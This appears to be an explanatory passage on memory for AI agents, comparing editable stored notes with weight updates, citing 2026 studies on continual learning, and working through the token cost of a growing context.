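Stored text is much easier to correct and restore than weights. An owner can read a note, change it and keep the old version, whereas subtracting an edit from a model's weights can disturb later edits. But correcting one note doesn't correct the conclusions drawn from it. If an agent used an outdated price column to write "most electronics cost under $50", correcting the column name leaves that sentence unchanged unless the system recorded the sentence's source. Repeated rewriting can also spoil good notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines this by building notes from the same experience either all at once or in batches.

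A dated record of each change, like the one Chronos uses, suits concepts that may return to an earlier form. It can store a change from "vehicle" to "car" and back to "vehicle" without contradiction. Weight updates leave no such record, but they also don't depend on a search finding the right entry.

The better method probably depends on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on new subject areas, sequences of agent tasks, gradual drift and changed facts, and found that these changes need different kinds of update. Continual Learning Bench has not tested weight updates. Asawa expects them to matter most in the long run, but thinks models may need to be trained from scratch to become good at learning.

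Cost also depends on how the model is used. Suppose each of 40 problems adds 2,000 tokens to a plain context. The model then reads 2,000 tokens for the first problem, 4,000 for the second and 80,000 for the last. The total is 1.64 million, over 20 times as many as it would read without memory. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, reading would cost $16.40 instead of $0.80, though providers often charge less for repeated text. Retrieval limits how much text the model reads but can miss relevant information. A weight update costs more at the start but nothing extra per question, so it best suits knowledge that many questions need and that is unlikely to change soon.
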